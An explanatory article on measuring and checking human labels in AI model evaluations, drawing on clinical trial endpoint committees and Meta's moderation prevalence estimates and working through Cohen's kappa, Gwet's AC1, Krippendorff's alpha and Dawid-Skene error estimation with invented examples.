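# Reliability of human labels when evaluating model outputs

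## What human labels are and how two fields check them

Human labels are judgements that people record about individual items so that the judgements can be counted. People who evaluate language models rely heavily on these labels. They have raters mark each of a model's answers as correct or incorrect, harmful or harmless, and turn the marks into a score. Developers use the score to compare models or to decide whether one is ready for release. Two older fields depend on the same kind of judgement and have built procedures for checking it. Social media companies employ people to decide whether posts break their rules, and clinical trials have doctors decide whether a patient has had an event that the trial counts.

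An invented case shows why human labels need checking. A man tells a model that he has been drinking heavily every evening this week and asks how much paracetamol he can take for a headache. The model replies that an adult can take up to 4 grams in 24 hours, in spaced doses. A pharmacist labels the answer harmless because it matches the packet. A liver specialist labels it harmful because heavy drinkers may need a lower limit and the model ignored the man's drinking.

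Suppose the test contains 20 answers, the two raters agree that one other answer is harmful, and the developer will release the model only if no more than 5% of its answers are harmful. The model passes with the pharmacist's label, which puts the harmful share at 5%, and fails with the specialist's, which puts it at 10%. Neither rater was careless. The pharmacist judged whether the advice is sound for adults in general, and the specialist judged whether it is sound for this man. In a longer test, one disputed answer would affect the score less, but the raters would disagree again on every answer of the same type.

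### The basic terms

In the table, a "positive" item is one that has the property the raters are looking for, such as being harmful.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item | The single thing that a rater judges | The paracetamol answer; a post; a patient's record of a suspected heart attack |
| Rater | A person who judges items | The pharmacist |
| Label | The category or score that a rater gives an item | "Harmful" |
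| Reference label | The label that the evaluators treat as correct after all checks, whether or not it is correct | A third expert sides with the pharmacist, and the answer enters the results as harmless |
| Rubric | The written criteria by which raters label items | "Label an answer harmful if it could injure a reader who followed it" |
| Reliability | How far repeated or independent labelling of the same items gives the same labels | Two raters give the same label to 95 of 100 answers |
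| Validity | How far the labels capture what the evaluators want to measure | Raters who mark every mention of a drug as harmful agree perfectly, but their labels do not measure harm |
| Sensitivity | The share of truly positive items that a rater labels positive | A rater who catches 9 of 10 harmful answers has a sensitivity of 90% |
| False-positive rate | The share of truly negative items that a rater labels positive | A rater who flags 3 of 100 harmless answers has a rate of 3% |
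| Prevalence | The true share of positive items in the set | If 30 of 600 answers are harmful, prevalence is 5% |

Evaluators can observe reliability directly by having people label the same items again. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are harder to measure because both require knowing the true labels. Evaluators instead compare a rater's labels with reference labels and hope these are close enough to the truth.

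### How an endpoint committee works

A clinical trial judges a treatment by an endpoint, an event or measurement that the researchers name in advance, such as death from heart disease or a hospital stay for heart failure. Large trials collect reports of these events from doctors at many hospitals, whose diagnostic habits differ. Many trials therefore send the reports to an endpoint committee, a central group of experts who decide whether each event meets the trial's definition. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* (Godolphin, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) cites a count in which more than 80% of cardiovascular trials include some form of this review.

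*Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in seven trials sponsored by the drug company Novartis, with 46,691 patients in total. First, a doctor at one of the hospitals reports an event, such as a patient being hospitalized with heart failure. The trial staff then send the committee a dossier on the event. Two experts who don't know which treatment the patient received read the dossier and independently decide whether the event meets the criteria in the committee's charter. If they agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, the whole committee discusses the case and tries to reach a consensus, and the chair breaks any tie.

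These committees often overruled the hospitals. Across the seven trials, they confirmed between 61.6% and 88.0% of the heart failure hospitalisations that site doctors had reported. In the trial with the lowest rate, they confirmed 419 of about 680 events. Confirmation rates were higher for deaths from cardiovascular causes, ranging from 87.9% to 99.2%. The committee's decision becomes the reference label, even though a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the diagnosis was wrong. Wandel and colleagues point out that strict criteria can lead a committee to reject a relevant event merely because the paperwork is incomplete.

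A committee that starts from reports can also more easily remove false alarms than find events the hospitals missed. The committees in the Novartis trials could add unreported events they found while reading a dossier, but they would have missed any event that left no evidence in a dossier.

Some trials have only one expert review each event. ENOS, a stroke trial with 4,011 patients, tested a skin patch that lowers blood pressure, and its site doctors knew who was wearing one. Two outside experts, blinded to treatment, shared the job of reviewing the 1,473 serious adverse events that the doctors reported, with one expert assigned to each event. That expert saw the doctor's form, clinical notes, scans and laboratory results, could ask the hospital for more, and took any doubts to the chief investigator, who was also blinded. The experts finished 88% of the reviews within a day, but another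 9% took at least 90 days because the necessary information was not readily available. Godolphin and colleagues found that the reviews left the trial's main safety conclusions unchanged, though this is one trial's result and other trials differ.

Regulators encourage endpoint committees but do not require them everywhere. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree common standards, leaves the decision to the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. The European Medicines Agency's version of the ICH guideline, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), allows sponsors to set up a committee "where appropriate". Its members should typically not know who received which treatment, even if the patients and their doctors do. The guideline also calls for members with relevant expertise and managed conflicts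 of interest, written operating procedures, and a record of the committee's decisions. It does not specify how many experts should review each event.

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and EMA have been more specific about when a committee is worth using. In the guidelines that Godolphin and colleagues quote, the agencies single out endpoints that are complex or partly subjective and trials in which people know which treatment is being given. Both agencies have also called for committees to assess cardiovascular outcomes in trials of diabetes drugs. In 2024, FDA issued *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, a draft that it marks as not final or in effect. According to a guest column in the trade publication Clinical Leader (2024), FDA strongly suggests in the draft that sponsors have a committee review important endpoints, but does not want the trial's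 data monitoring committee to do this. That committee watches the results as they accumulate and may already have seen which treatment is ahead.

### How Meta measures rule-breaking content

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes estimates of how much rule-breaking content people see on the two platforms. It counts views, since one post may reach nobody and another a million people. The company described its method in an appendix to the *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*, which covers the last quarter of 2021. (The accountants who examined the report did not examine the appendix.)

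Meta first draws a sample of views. For some types of violation, it samples more heavily where it expects to find them, for instance in groups if violations are more common there than in the main feed. Reviewers then label the content in each view as violating or not, following operational guidelines that Meta derives from its public rules. At least two people review every sample, and a third decides if they disagree. From these labels, Meta estimates the number of violating views and divides it by the total number of views. For hate speech on Facebook in that quarter, the estimate was 0.02% to 0.03%, or two to three views in every 10,000.

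Meta's review process closely resembles an endpoint committee, with two differences. Meta's reviewers work from a random sample, so they can find violations that nobody has reported, which trial committees mostly cannot do. Meta also settles a disagreement with one more vote, while trial committees discuss the case. Meta's stated commitment to double review is weaker than it once was, and its current page about prevalence includes only the statement that it "may have two people review a sample".

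The published range accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes, and Meta's figures show that changes in labelling can shift the estimate. On Instagram, the estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. It had given the same explanation for most of the increases it reported a quarter earlier, and for a rise in violent content on Facebook in 2024. The Instagram figure therefore grew by roughly half without, by Meta's account, a matching change in what people saw. If the new training did make the labels more accurate, the older estimates were too low, and any second and third opinions used in them had not exposed the problem.

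Human reviewers may not have produced all the labels behind Meta's newest figures. In March 2026, Meta announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. The next *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), for the first half of the year, estimates that adult nudity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter.

### Everyday enforcement is a different job

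The reviewers who label samples for these estimates are doing measurement, but most moderation is enforcement. A person or system decides whether a particular post stays up, and that may be the only decision made about it. Silver described this work in *Hard Questions* in 2018, when she was Facebook's vice-president of operations and the company had about 7,500 reviewers. Each reviewer worked through a queue of reported posts. Facebook audited a sample of the decisions every week, and audited the auditors too, but posts outside the sample got no routine second review. Silver wrote that two people reviewing the same posts would in theory always make the same decision, but that judgements can vary when policies are not specific enough.

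An appeal can bring a second review, but most decisions are never appealed. In the last quarter of 2021, Meta acted on 17.4 million pieces of content on Facebook as hate speech and received appeals on about 770,000, or some 4%. Meta estimates that around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. These estimates don't count posts that reviewers or software wrongly left up.

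Software is also taking over more of this work. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that, according to Meta employees who spoke to The Guardian, the company has cut some moderation teams to a half or a third of their former size. Meta replied that its latest systems make 13% fewer errors on average than human reviewers and detect 10% more real violations. These figures come from internal tests that nobody outside the company has verified, and Infobae found no account of what Meta had counted as an error. This is the same problem as with the paracetamol answer, because someone must decide which labels are right before anyone can say that a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person.

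### The same steps with a language model

An evaluation of a language model can follow much the same steps. The evaluators choose a set of prompts, collect the model's answers and write a rubric. Raters label each answer, ideally without seeing one another's labels. Where labels conflict, the evaluators take a majority vote, bring in another rater or ask an expert. They then report the share of answers with a given reference label. The choice of prompts corresponds to Meta's sampling, and the identity of the model corresponds to the treatment in a trial, because a rater who knows which company built the model may judge its answers more leniently or more harshly.

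Evaluators can also skip steps. If one rater reads each answer once and nobody rereads it, the labelling is more like working through a moderator's queue than like Meta's prevalence work, even though it produces a measurement.

An invented example in which the truth is known can show what the checks can do. One model has given 1,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful. Each rater has a sensitivity of 80%, the chance of labeling a harmful answer "harmful", and a false-positive rate of 2%, the chance of giving a harmless answer that label. The raters' errors are independent, so one rater's mistake on an answer doesn't make the next rater more likely to get it wrong. This last assumption is generous, because several raters would probably miss the same dangerous answer if it were written in calm, expert-sounding prose.

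Content moderation and clinical trials use four methods to guard against errors like these. The first is measuring agreement between raters, often with kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. This guards against scores that depend on who did the rating. In double labelling, two raters judge the same item independently, so that one person's lapse doesn't pass straight into the result. When they disagree, blinded adjudication provides a set procedure for reaching a reference label and keeps the people who decide from favouring a treatment or a model. Written criteria guard against raters answering different questions, as the pharmacist and the liver specialist did. A rubric that told them to judge the advice for the person who asked would have settled which question to answer, though they might still have disagreed about the dose.

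## Measuring how far raters agree

Percent agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. Suppose two raters each read all 1,000 answers in the running example. The chance that both flag a given harmful answer is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they should both flag 32 of the 50, both miss 2 (0.2 × 0.2 × 50) and disagree on the other 16. Of the 950 harmless answers, they both flag 0.38 on average (0.02 × 0.02 × 950), disagree on 37.24 and both pass 912.38. The table adds these expected counts together.

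| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First rater: harmful | 32.38 | 26.62 | 59 |
| First rater: harmless | 26.62 | 914.38 | 941 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The raters agree on 32.38 + 914.38 = 946.76 answers, or 94.7%. This figure is high mostly because nearly all the answers are harmless. If the second rater stopped reading and marked everything "harmless", the first rater would still flag 59 answers, and the two would agree on the other 941, or 94.1%, which is only about half a percentage point lower.

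Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each flagged answers at random, at their own actual rate. Each rater flags 5.9% of the answers, so they would both flag an answer with probability 0.059² and both pass it with probability 0.941², which add up to 0.889. Kappa is therefore (0.9468 − 0.8890) / (1 − 0.8890) = 0.0578 / 0.1110, or about 0.52. This means the raters achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. With the rater who marks everything harmless, observed and expected agreement are both 94.1%, so kappa is 0. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance.

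### How the share of harmful answers changes kappa

Kappa depends on the items as well as the raters. In the next table, the two raters and their sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same, and only the number of harmful answers among the 1,000 changes.

| Harmful answers | Flags per rater | Both flag | Raters split | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
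| 500 | 410 | 320.20 | 179.60 | 82.0% | 51.6% | 0.63 |
| 50 | 59 | 32.38 | 53.24 | 94.7% | 88.9% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 6.80 | 42.01 | 95.8% | 94.6% | 0.22 |

As harmful answers become rarer, percent agreement rises and kappa falls, although nobody has become better or worse at the job. A second formula gives the same results and shows the reason. For two independent raters with identical error rates,

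kappa = p(1 − p)(s − f)² / [q(1 − q)]

where p is prevalence, s is sensitivity, f is the false-positive rate and q is the share of answers that each rater flags. At 1% harmful this comes to 0.0099 × 0.6084 / (0.0278 × 0.9722), which is again 0.22. The numerator shrinks almost in step with prevalence. The denominator can't shrink nearly as far, because the raters go on flagging 2% of the harmless answers however few harmful ones there are.

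When 50% of answers are harmful, 400 of a rater's 410 flags are correct. When 1% are harmful, only 8 of about 28 are correct. The other 20 are false alarms, and because the two raters make false alarms independently, they seldom wrongly flag the same answer.

This matters because evaluators often test for rare harms. At 1% prevalence, the rater who marks everything harmless would agree with a working rater on 97.2% of answers, while two working raters would agree on 95.8%, so an evaluator who picked raters by percent agreement would pick the one who marks everything harmless. Kappa avoids that mistake, but it changes with prevalence. If evaluators measure kappa on a pilot set that is half harmful and then run the real test at 1%, they will report 0.63 for labels whose kappa is 0.22. They may also see kappa differ between two models only because one model gives more harmful answers. At the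 prevalence of 0.02–0.03% that Meta reported for hate speech on Facebook, these invented raters would agree on 96% of a purely random sample but have a kappa below 0.01.

One remedy is to report agreement separately for each label. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, an article from the BMJ group, argues that this is the most informative measure for a doctor with a two-by-two table. In the running example, each rater flags 59 answers and 32.38 of those are shared, so agreement on "harmful" is 32.38 / 59, or 55%. This means that when one rater flags an answer, the chance that the other did too is only slightly better than even. Agreement on "harmless" is 97%. Agreement on "harmful" is 78% when half the answers are harmful and 24% when 1% are. The measure therefore depends on prevalence, as kappa does, but it is easier to interpret.

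### The dispute over correcting for chance

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. One is the pattern above, in which kappa is low although the raters agree on nearly everything. The statistician Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, counts it among kappa's well-documented deficiencies. The other is that, at the same observed agreement, raters who differ in strictness can get a higher kappa than raters who don't. Suppose two raters read 100 answers, both flag 40, both pass 20 and disagree on 40, so observed agreement is 60%. If each rater flags half of the disputed answers, each flags 60 in total, expected agreement is 52% and kappa is 0.17. If one rater flags all the disputed answers, that rater flags 80 in total and the other rater flags 40. Expected agreement drops to 44% and kappa rises to 0.29.

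Gwet responded with a new statistic, AC1, in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). It has the same form as kappa but estimates expected agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters flag. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this can never exceed 0.5, even if some raters label at random. Gwet regards that ceiling as correct and blames kappa's paradoxes on a chance term that can approach 1. The reasoning is that careful raters don't guess on most items, so a formula that expects 89% agreement by chance overestimates chance agreement. In the running example, AC1's expected agreement is 2 × 0.059 × 0.941 = 0.111, and AC1 is 0.94, while kappa is 0.52.

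Real ratings show such gaps too. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports how four pairs of raters diagnosed schizoid personality disorder. The pairs agreed on 88% to 100% of cases. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and their AC1 values, in the same order, were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000. The choice of statistic also affects the ranking, since the second pair ranks below the third on kappa but above it on AC1.

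Defenders of kappa reply that its fall at low prevalence is informative. If the raters' job is to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, a set with almost no harmful answers gives them little chance to show that they can. Krippendorff built this idea into his own statistic, alpha. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), alpha is zero when observers cannot distinguish among the units or assign values to them at random. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* makes a more practical case from epidemiology. Labelling errors weaken the association that a study finds between, say, an exposure and a disease, and under certain circumstances kappa reflects by how much. Similarly, kappa in the running example equals the square of the correlation between one rater's labels and the truth, because the two raters are equally good and err independently. That correlation falls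 from 0.79 at 50% prevalence to 0.47 at 1%. The argument fails if the raters tend to make the same mistakes, and the *Reappraisal* warns about errors that are not independent.

AC1 has a paradox too, because it can be close to 1 even when two raters never flag the same answer. If each rater flags 10 of 1,000 answers as harmful, with no overlap, they agree on 98% of the answers. AC1 is then 0.98, while kappa is −0.01.

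Krippendorff and his critics partly disagree about what reliability means. In *Do not force agreement* (2016), critics argue that a reliability coefficient indicates how far raters' labels match, and they complain that Krippendorff himself once treated reliability and agreement as synonyms. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes a near consensus around Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha that growing criticism since 2013 may be ending. It also cites a comparison in which 20 indices gave significantly different results on the same datasets.

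I think the invented pair with an AC1 of 0.98 is a decisive reason not to use AC1 alone in a test of rare harms. Kappa alone is not much better, since a reader can't tell whether a value of 0.22 comes from poor raters or few harmful answers. *The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* (2018) recommends always reporting kappa together with the study's original results. With two raters and two labels, those results are four counts, from which readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer. These counts are not enough to estimate the raters' error rates.

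### Other scales and larger groups of raters

Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who sort the same items into unordered categories. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) surveys the alternatives for language tasks and is the main source for the table.

| Statistic | What it adds | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted kappa | Partial credit for near misses | Two raters and an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 for severity |
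| Fleiss' kappa | More than two raters | Every item has the same number of labels, in unordered categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, missing labels, most kinds of scale | Each rater covers only part of the set |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Raters give marks, such as 0 to 100 for quality |
| Gwet's AC1 | A chance estimate that is less sensitive to rare categories | One category is very common; report it beside kappa and the raw counts |

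Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement according to its size. On a five-level scale, a one-level disagreement gets a sixteenth of the penalty for a four-level disagreement with quadratic weights, and a quarter with linear weights. The same labels can therefore give different kappa values, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the evaluators report which weights they used.

Fleiss' kappa counts the pairs of raters who gave an item the same label. If two of three raters call an answer harmful and the third does not, one of the three pairs matches, so the answer scores one third. The statistic averages these scores over all items and then corrects for expected agreement as Cohen's kappa does, estimating it from the overall share of labels in each category. Adding raters does not remove the prevalence effect. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one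 or more (hierarchical)* shows that statistics of this type come out higher when raters use all categories about equally often, and recommends checking each category separately.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For categories, it is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't; for numbers, it is often the squared difference. Alpha is calculated from whatever pairs of labels exist, so it still works when forty raters each read only fifty of the answers. When two raters label everything, alpha approximately equals Cohen's kappa, though James treats the two as identical. They differ noticeably when one rater is much stricter, because alpha pools the two raters' labels before estimating chance agreement, while kappa uses each rater's own rate.

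The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. It has several versions, and choosing the wrong one can hide a problem. Suppose one rater gives three answers 2, 4 and 6, and another gives them 4, 6 and 8. The version that measures consistency is 1, because the raters order and space the answers identically, while the version that measures absolute agreement is 0.67, because one rater is always two points more generous. Consistency is enough for ranking models if every rater scores every model, but absolute agreement matters if a model has to score above a fixed mark to pass. Some versions describe the average of several raters' scores, which is more reliable than one rater's score, and readers can easily confuse these with the single-rater versions.

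### Agreement in recent evaluations

Two papers from 2026 show how much these choices affect published figures. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, an Italian language model that often accepts a falsehood planted in a question. They chose 25 prompts on which the model repeated the falsehood even though the right name was detectable in its internal activity. They then interfered with that activity and had the model answer again. Two people labelled the new answers without knowing which intervention had produced them. The rubric had five levels, with separate labels for partial corrections and for answers that had got worse, but the main result only distinguished corrected answers from uncorrected ones.

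In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present software that uses language models to grade text against written criteria. To test it, they generated 100 chatbot conversations with reference labels for six criteria, and collected a second set of annotations for 50 of them. They also had two language models grade reports from three AI research systems against 931 yes-or-no criteria, giving 2,793 pairs of judgements.

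| Evaluation | Who labelled | Items | Scale | Percent agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davide and Collovà | Two people | 25 answers | Two-way | 84% | 0.68 |
| Davide and Collovà | The same two people | The same 25 answers | Five-level | 68% | 0.54 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Second annotation against synthetic reference labels | 50 conversations | Six criteria of mixed types | Not a single figure | 0.69 (mean) |
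| Rao and Callison-Burch | Two automated graders | 2,793 judgements | Two-way | 78.5% | 0.53 |

The two kappas from Davide and Collovà come from the same reading of the same answers. The five-level kappa is 0.54 in their abstract and main results, though a later sentence gives it as 0.45. With five levels, the annotators disagreed about eight answers. In four of these, both labels were on the same side of the line between corrected and not corrected, so the disagreement disappears when the levels are merged. Chance agreement is lower with five levels than with two (about 30% compared with 50%), but observed agreement is so much lower that kappa is lower too. Davide and Collovà base their conclusions on the two-way labels and use the finer ones only for description, which is reasonable. It would be less so if evaluators tried several ways of merging levels and published the one with the highest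 kappa.

The 0.69 from Rao and Callison-Burch measures something different from the 0.68. It is the average agreement, over six criteria, between annotations and the labels that came with synthetic conversations, so it doesn't measure how far two people reading real conversations would agree. Their automated graders have nearly the same kappa as the invented raters in the running example (0.53 against 0.52), but the graders' percent agreement is 16 points lower. Neither kappa nor percent agreement is enough on its own to tell which pair did better work.

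Davide and Collovà calculated agreement before the annotators settled their differences, and they published the raw annotations. Once two raters have resolved every disagreement, they agree on 100% of items, whether they began at 95% or 60%. Evaluators want to know how consistently the written criteria lead separate readers to the same label, and only the independent labels show that. The equivalent in a clinical trial's endpoint committee is the two experts' verdicts before the full committee meets. Evaluators can also distort the figure by letting raters see each other's labels or by dropping the hardest items as "unclear" before calculating it.

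Raters can talk to each other during a pilot, and it is often useful. Davide and Collovà found after a first pass that annotators were misreading the label "no regression", so they renamed it "already correct". But a team that improves its rubric by discussing 50 answers should measure agreement on new ones, because the raters will remember what the group decided about those 50.

### Why a kappa needs an interval more than a label

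Many papers describe kappa values in words using the bands that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists them: 0.00 to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and 0.81 to 1.00 almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide.

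The bands are arbitrary, and the prevalence effect means that the same raters can fall into different ones. Agreement between the two invented raters is "substantial" when half the answers are harmful, "moderate" when 5% are and "fair" when 1% are. The bands do not carry over to other statistics either. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1, because its values are not comparable with kappa's. For the least reliable of the four pairs who diagnosed schizoid personality disorder, switching from kappa to AC1 changes the label from "moderate" to "substantial" even though the ratings are the same.

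An agreement threshold is more defensible when it is based on how much error the conclusion can tolerate. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, using 300 time measurements that three experts had made from video. They simulated 4,900 raters by adding different mixtures of systematic and random error to the experts' averaged results. This let them estimate how much error corresponded to a given level of agreement on that task. Evaluators of a language model could do the same with simulated labels to find the kappa at which the model's pass or fail result begins to change.

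A kappa from a small sample may be far from the value a larger sample would give. Davide and Collovà's annotators marked 13 and 11 of the 25 answers as corrected. These counts and their kappa of 0.68 are enough to reconstruct the two-way table. The standard large-sample formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.96 for kappa, which runs from mediocre to near-perfect agreement.

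Rare labels widen the interval further. If evaluators double-label 100 answers from the running example, they can expect about 5 harmful answers, 5 disagreements, and an interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.88 around the expected kappa of 0.52. To estimate kappa to within 0.1 either way, they would need about 240 answers if half were harmful and about 1,270 if 5% were, which is more than the whole test contains. A clinical reading study, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, reports a calculated sample size of 59 cases for testing kappa against a value of 0.50. At 5% prevalence, 59 answers would include only about three harmful ones. For more than two raters, Gwet shows that the variance formula commonly used for Fleiss' kappa is not valid for constructing confidence intervals.

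### Asking the same rater twice

Raters disagree with themselves as well as with one another. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* distinguishes between whether a doctor's colleagues would make the same diagnosis and whether the doctor would make it again. The scintigraphy study measured both kinds of agreement by having its readers interpret scans of hip and knee prostheses a second time.

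Over many answers, two raters can't be expected to agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with themselves. Suppose rater A flags a certain answer with probability a each time they read it, and rater B flags it with probability b. A's labels on two separate readings match with probability a² + (1 − a)², and B's with probability b² + (1 − b)². A and B match each other with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Subtracting this from the average of the two self-agreement probabilities leaves (a − b)², which can't be negative. For example, if a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the raters agree with themselves 82% and 52% of the time, an average of 67%, and with each other 58% of the time. Because the limit holds for each answer, it also holds for the average over many answers.

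Evaluators can use the gap between the two figures to distinguish random mistakes from differences in standards. The raters in the running example have the same error rates and make all their mistakes at random, so each would match their own earlier labels on 94.7% of answers, exactly as often as they match each other. Discussing the definition of harm would not help, because they already share one. The pharmacist and the liver specialist, by contrast, would each probably give the paracetamol answer the same label every time, and they disagree only because they apply different standards. *The meaning of kappa* (Guggenmoos-Holzmann, 1996) ties the right form of chance correction for two-by-two tables to how consistent each rater is, so a second pass can also help evaluators choose a statistic.

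The limit holds only if the rater judges each answer afresh the second time. A rater who remembers calling an answer harmless yesterday is likely to call it harmless again, and the self-agreement figure then measures memory. Evaluators can reduce this effect by leaving a few weeks between passes, shuffling the order and mixing repeated answers with new ones.

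## Why agreement does not prove that labels are right

When two raters agree on 94.7% of answers, evaluators may conclude that the labels are mostly correct. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Two competent raters labelled the same answers without conferring.
2. They gave nearly all the answers the same label.
3. A competent rater seldom mislabels an answer, so two of them will very rarely mislabel the same one.
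4. Where the raters agree, the label is therefore almost certainly right.

The third step relies on the unstated assumption that raters err independently, as the invented raters do. Two raters who each miss 20% of harmful answers will both miss 4% of them if their errors are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same ones.

If raters make errors independently, their agreement is good evidence that a label is right. The two raters in the running example agree on 946.76 answers, and 99.7% of those shared labels are right. The other 2.38 are wrong: both raters pass 2 harmful answers and flag 0.38 harmless ones.

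### A blind spot that every rater shares

Suppose instead that 20 of the 50 harmful answers look harmless to every rater, perhaps because they give a dangerous dose in the tone of a medical textbook. The raters handle the other 980 as before, flagging 80% of the remaining 30 harmful answers and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Independent errors | 20 harmful answers look harmless to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
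| Percent agreement | 94.7% | 95.3% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Answers that each rater flags | 59 | 43 |
| Harmful answers that each rater catches | 40 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 48% |
| Harmful answers that both raters pass | 2 | 21.2 |

Agreement rises slightly because the raters never disagree about the 20 answers that fool them both. But each rater's sensitivity falls from 80% to 48%, and the number of harmful answers that both raters miss increases tenfold. If the evaluators send only disagreements to a third person, nobody will recheck the answers that both raters missed.

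Kappa does fall, but the evaluators couldn't treat the drop as a warning. If the set had contained only 30 harmful answers and the raters had made independent errors, they would have agreed on 95.2% of answers, with the same kappa of 0.43. The labels look almost the same whether the model gave 30 harmful answers or 50, 20 of which were well disguised.

### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

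Evaluators often lack the true labels needed to calculate a rater's error rates. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, cite a count in which about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined standard of truth. They also warn against treating a senior clinician as infallible. When the senior clinician is wrong, a junior's correct diagnosis will count as an error.

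Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each person's error rates from the labels alone. They were working on patient records, in which many entries may be wrong and the true value is unavailable. In their example, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them rated each patient three times.

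The method describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label to items of each true category. All the raters in the running example have this one:

| | Rater's label: harmful | Rater's label: harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly harmful | 80% | 20% |
| Truly harmless | 2% | 98% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so a yes-or-no label leaves two unknown rates per rater. A four-point scale leaves 12 per rater, or 60 for the five anaesthetists.

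The difficulty is circular. Anyone who knew the true labels could work out the confusion matrices, and anyone who knew the matrices could work out the likely true labels. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the prevalence of each category and every rater's confusion matrix.
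3. Use those figures to calculate the probability that each item belongs to each category, given the labels it received and who gave them.
4. Repeat the second step with these probabilities in place of the guesses, then the third, and continue until the figures stop changing.

Suppose three of the invented raters have read every answer and the calculation has reached the right error rates. If two raters flag an answer and one passes it, the weight for "harmful" is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0064, and the weight for "harmless" is 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.00037, so the probability that the answer is harmful is 94.5%. If only one rater flags it, the probability is 8%. In the next round, an answer with two flags counts as 0.945 of a harmful answer and 0.055 of a harmless one, whereas a majority vote would count it as harmful. Unlike a majority vote, the method also gives more weight to raters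 who seem more accurate.

This procedure is an instance of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call a "slow but sure" way to reach the estimates that best fit the labels. It is still used in software such as Toloka's, whose *DawidSkene* documentation describes the same alternation between estimating the true labels and estimating each worker's errors.

Walter and Irwig applied this kind of model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers looked for pleural thickening, which is scarring of the membrane around the lungs. The published counts show that every pair of readers agreed on at least 93% of the X-rays. Yet by the model's estimates, the individual readers missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of the men who had the condition. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, but they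 show that readers can agree often and still miss many cases, even when their errors are assumed to be independent.

Taking the majority opinion as the truth would have lowered the three readers' measured miss rates to 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%, because men whom two or more readers missed would no longer have counted as having the condition.

### Why two raters are too few

Labels from two raters don't contain enough information for the method to work. Yes-or-no labels give four counts, only three of which are free to vary because they add up to the number of items. The method has to estimate five unknowns: the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

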